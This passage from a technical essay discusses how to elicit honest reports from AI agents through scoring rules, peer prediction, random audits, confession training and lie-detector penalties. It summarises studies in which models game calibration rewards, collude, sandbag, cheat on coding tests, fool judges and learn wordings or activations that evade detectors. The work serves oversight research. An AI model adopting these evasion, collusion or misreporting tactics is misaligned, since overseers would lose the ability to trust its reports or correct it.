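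A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards a forecast according to what happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement would lower that expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general description of such rules in 1956 and traces their use in meteorology, economics and psychology to the 1970s.

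The quadratic rule, or *Brier score*, sets the penalty at (r − a)². If the agent believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on r, and (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. With p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.25 for reporting 0.1 and 0.30 for reporting 0.

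The incentive to report accurately is weak near the truth, since reporting 0.2 instead of 0.3 adds only 0.01 to the penalty. If the agent also loses b for each unit of risk it reports, perhaps because high figures get its jobs stopped, its best report is p − b/2. Multiplying the quadratic penalty by w reduces the understatement to b/(2w), which seems to favour a heavy penalty.

A heavy penalty can reward deliberately wrong answers when the agent also controls what it is forecasting. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions and state their confidence. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, minus the quadratic penalty on the stated confidence. With honest confidence p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model gains by answering as well as it can. If the penalty were twice as large, the expected reward would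 be p(2p − 1). A model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would then earn −0.12 on average for giving it, but could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for avoiding this. The rule must be proper, and when confidence is almost zero, it must reward a right answer at least as much as a wrong one. The quadratic rule meets this condition as long as the penalty's weight is no more than the reward for a right answer. The logarithmic rule, another standard proper rule, fails at any weight because its penalties have no limit. In the paper's experiments, some models trained under rules that fail the condition learned to answer selected questions wrongly with low confidence. An agent rewarded mainly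 for forecasting whether its own change will fail could likewise guarantee a correct forecast by breaking something.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, training with Damani and colleagues' rule gave a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right) of 0.03, against 0.37 for training for right answers alone. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. But a right HotpotQA answer received higher confidence than a wrong one only about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An operator could therefore estimate the number of wrong answers well but would be much worse at identifying them.

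### Paying for agreement between reporters

Most reports go unverified. *Peer prediction* works without verification by rewarding a reporter when its report helps predict another reporter's. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) makes the reward equal to the mutual information between the two reports.

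Let reporter 1 see X₁ and send R₁, while reporter 2 sends R₂. Whatever rule reporter 1 uses to turn X₁ into R₁, the rule is a form of data processing, so

I(R₁;R₂) ≤ I(X₁;R₂).

The right side is the reward reporter 1 would get for reporting exactly what it saw. The data-processing inequality, which limited what a monitor could recover from a report, now helps the monitor, because it means a reporter cannot raise its own reward by garbling what it knows, whatever the other reporter does. Nor can it raise the other's reward this way, since both get the same amount.

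Suppose half the jobs in a sample contain an incident, and two reporters each see the truth 90% of the time, with independent errors. If both report honestly, they agree on 82% of jobs. The table shows the reward reporter 1 receives under different rules while reporter 2 stays honest.

| Reporter 1's rule | Payment per job |
|---|---|
| Report what it saw | 0.32 bits |
| Hide half the incidents it saw | 0.10 bits |
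| Always report "nothing to report" | 0 bits |
| Reverse every report | 0.32 bits |

The payment also works on average when incidents are rare, but it is noisy. In the running example, two monitors with independent 1% errors would each earn about 22 bits a day, and a monitor that hid one of the ten incidents would earn about 18. But the number of jobs that both monitors flag varies by about 3 from day to day, and each is worth about 3 bits, so the loss would take weeks to stand out. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee also assumes a very large number of similar questions, because the payer has to estimate how the two sets of reports are related.

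### Relabelling, shortcuts and collusion

The last row of the table shows the *relabelling* problem, in which a reversed report carries the same information as an honest one and receives the same reward. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful mechanism can reward honest reporting more than consistent relabelling unless it uses prior knowledge about the answers. An operator usually has some such knowledge. If the monitor in the running example reversed its reports, it would flag about 9,900 jobs a day, and the operator would notice. But if "unauthorised data access" and "destructive change" were equally common, two reporters could swap those labels unnoticed unless the operator verified a few cases.

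Shared shortcuts are harder to prevent. The proof assumes that X₁ is everything the reporter knows that could help predict the other report, but both reporters also know the job number. Suppose they ignore the log and report whether that number is odd. They always agree, and each earns 1 bit per job, three times the honest payment. Real reporters might settle on something less obvious, such as whether the log contains the word "delete". *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that peer prediction cannot avoid this problem whenever reporters can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe. Two copies of one model can do this without agreeing to, because they tend to respond to the same features.

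Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on language models. A small model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability. On average, with accurate estimates, this increase is the mutual information between the answers. (The bonus for informative reasoning traces, described earlier, similarly rewards a trace for predicting the model's own output.)

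To test peer prediction as a training method, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the second stage used no answer key and the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts as the reward worked less well.

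The scores are much less reliable for individual answers. Depending on the pairing of expert and model, an honest copy outscored a deceptive copy of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An operator could use these scores to compare two models over thousands of mathematical tasks, but not to decide whether a particular job deleted a backup.

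Collusion also remains a problem. With one expert, deceptive models earned higher rewards than honest ones once at least half of a group of four was deceptive. Results were better with a smaller expert, but Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone.

### Random audits

Gao and colleagues also analyse a simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator checks some reports at random and pays for agreement with its own finding, while every unchecked report earns a fixed amount. They show that this scheme gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than a large class of peer-prediction mechanisms.

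Suppose a reporter gains g by hiding an incident, the operator checks a random share q of reports, and a detected lie costs the reporter L. The lie is worth g − qL on average, so honesty pays when

qL > g.

In the running example, suppose an engineer can check 200 of the day's 10,000 reports. Then q is 2%, and L must exceed 50g. Even if the reporter hid all ten incidents every day, the engineer would find one only about every five days, so the checks are useful mainly if they make lying unprofitable.

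The operator can do better by checking where incidents are likely. With the log described earlier, checking every alert takes about 208 checks a day and raises q to 80% for a deleted backup, so L need only exceed 1.25g. For a planted fault, which the log does not detect, q is still 2%, so L must still exceed 50g. These figures also assume that the agent cannot see which jobs raised alerts.

If a check exposes a lie with probability d and wrongly accuses an honest reporter with probability f, the condition becomes q(d − f)L > g. A less accurate check therefore requires a larger penalty, which also falls on honest reporters who are wrongly accused.

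Training limits how large L can be. If the trainer keeps all rewards between −1 and 1, detecting a lie can lower the reward by at most 2, so checking 2% of reports cannot deter a lie that raises the reward by more than 0.04. The trainer can instead reduce g. Much of the gain from hiding an incident may come from avoiding the penalty for admitting it, which the trainer can remove.

### A separate account that only honesty can improve

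Current agents often know more about their conduct than they tell users. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined AI agents that cheated on programming tasks. Nearly all recognised in their reasoning that they were cheating, but how much they disclosed varied widely by model. Many partial disclosures described the cheat in neutral terms, such as "compatibility value", without admitting that it broke the specification.

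OpenAI's confession training is meant to remove the model's reason for such wording. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

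The reward model has no answer key, so a false confession might fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the reward. If a false confession would succeed half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the reward model accepts an honest confession more than half the time. This is likely, because an admission shows the reward model where to look.

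OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting a false word count after each sentence. As training went on, the judge recognised fewer of the failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not repeat the run without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the rise it caused. A wrong word count is also unusually easy to verify once someone points it out.

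On other tests, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say so clearly, while the untrained version often said it was unsure. The exception was a sandbagging test, in which a high score would prevent the model's deployment. On that test, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to avoid a high score.

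The training may not have made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well without it, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after training, so the improvement may come mostly from more thorough reports. Confessions also cover only what the form asks about. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace, though some of those tests looked for the influence of a hint rather than for wrongdoing.

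Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied a model that did have a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model answers a factual question wrongly and admits it when asked. They then gave the original and trained models tasks with a secret second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told them to keep it confidential. The original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details under further questioning, depending on the task.

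This is stronger evidence of a change in honesty, since the instructions discouraged honesty. But the secret objective was written in the prompt, so the result does not show that a model would admit a goal it had acquired in training. The trained model also pursued the secret objectives as successfully as before. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that, as a side effect, the method leads the model to make more factual mistakes. Li and colleagues measured false admissions at 0% to 1%. In the running example, a rate of 1% would produce about 100 false admissions a day alongside the ten real incidents.

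Operators also have to decide how to respond to a confession. The training reward protects a model that confesses, but an operator may still stop the job or retrain the model to prevent the conduct. If the model takes those consequences into account, hiding the incident becomes worthwhile again. The protection, like a decoding rule announced in advance, works only if the model expects it to last.

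### Whether penalties teach better lies

The audit inequality assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. If a detector misses some kinds of lie, training that penalises detected lies will favour those kinds and may teach a model to tell them.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this objection. They built a set of 65,000 examples, each with a truthful response and one that contradicted information in the prompt. A detector checked a model's internal activations for signs of lying. They gave a reward of 1 for a truthful response, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one. An undetected lie therefore earns 1 more than the truth, and detection lowers a lie's reward by 3, so by the audit inequality honesty should earn more on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

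That prediction was far too optimistic for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on responses it generates itself. When the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, most of the trained models' responses were deceptive. The average detection rate was misleading because the models learned wordings that the detector missed. In one extreme case, every response began with the same cautious phrase, "Initial reports suggest".

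The audit condition should therefore use the detection rate for each possible lie and not the average. If training can reach a lie ℓ that brings a gain g(ℓ) and that a check exposes with probability d(ℓ), honesty requires

q·d(ℓ)·L > g(ℓ)

for every such ℓ. A single reliable way to fool the detector is enough to break the condition.

Evasion was not inevitable, however. These are three of the trained models:

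| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO learns from a fixed set of paired responses, so training never tests the model's own wordings against the detector. A strong penalty for moving away from the original, honest model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, increasing this penalty reduced deception under GRPO to close to zero.

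The experiment was deliberately harsh in rewarding undetected lies more than the truth. It may have been too easy in other respects, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and had already been through honesty training, and the lies plainly contradicted the prompt. Deception generally increased when Cundy and Gleave used a more accurate reward model, which suggests that better training methods could make evasion more common.

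*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports both honest and evasive outcomes in a more realistic setting, where models learned to cheat on programming tests. Some models' activations changed so that the detector no longer recognised deception, even without a penalty from the detector. Keeping a probe's readings out of the training reward, as an earlier section advised, is therefore not enough to keep the probe accurate.

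The objection applies to confessions too, since the judge is a kind of detector. It is weakest where the judge can easily verify an honest admission, as with word counts, and strongest where the judge cannot tell a true account from an invented one. Audits against physical facts are more robust, because rewording a report cannot make a deleted backup restorable, but an agent may switch to harm that the audit does not cover.

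Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong constraint that keeps the trained model close to an honest original, and an additional monitor that isn't used in training. In the running example, this monitor could be the engineer who checks the day's alerts. If the detector flags fewer lies each week while the engineer still finds about eight hidden incidents a day, the training has taught the agent to evade the detector.
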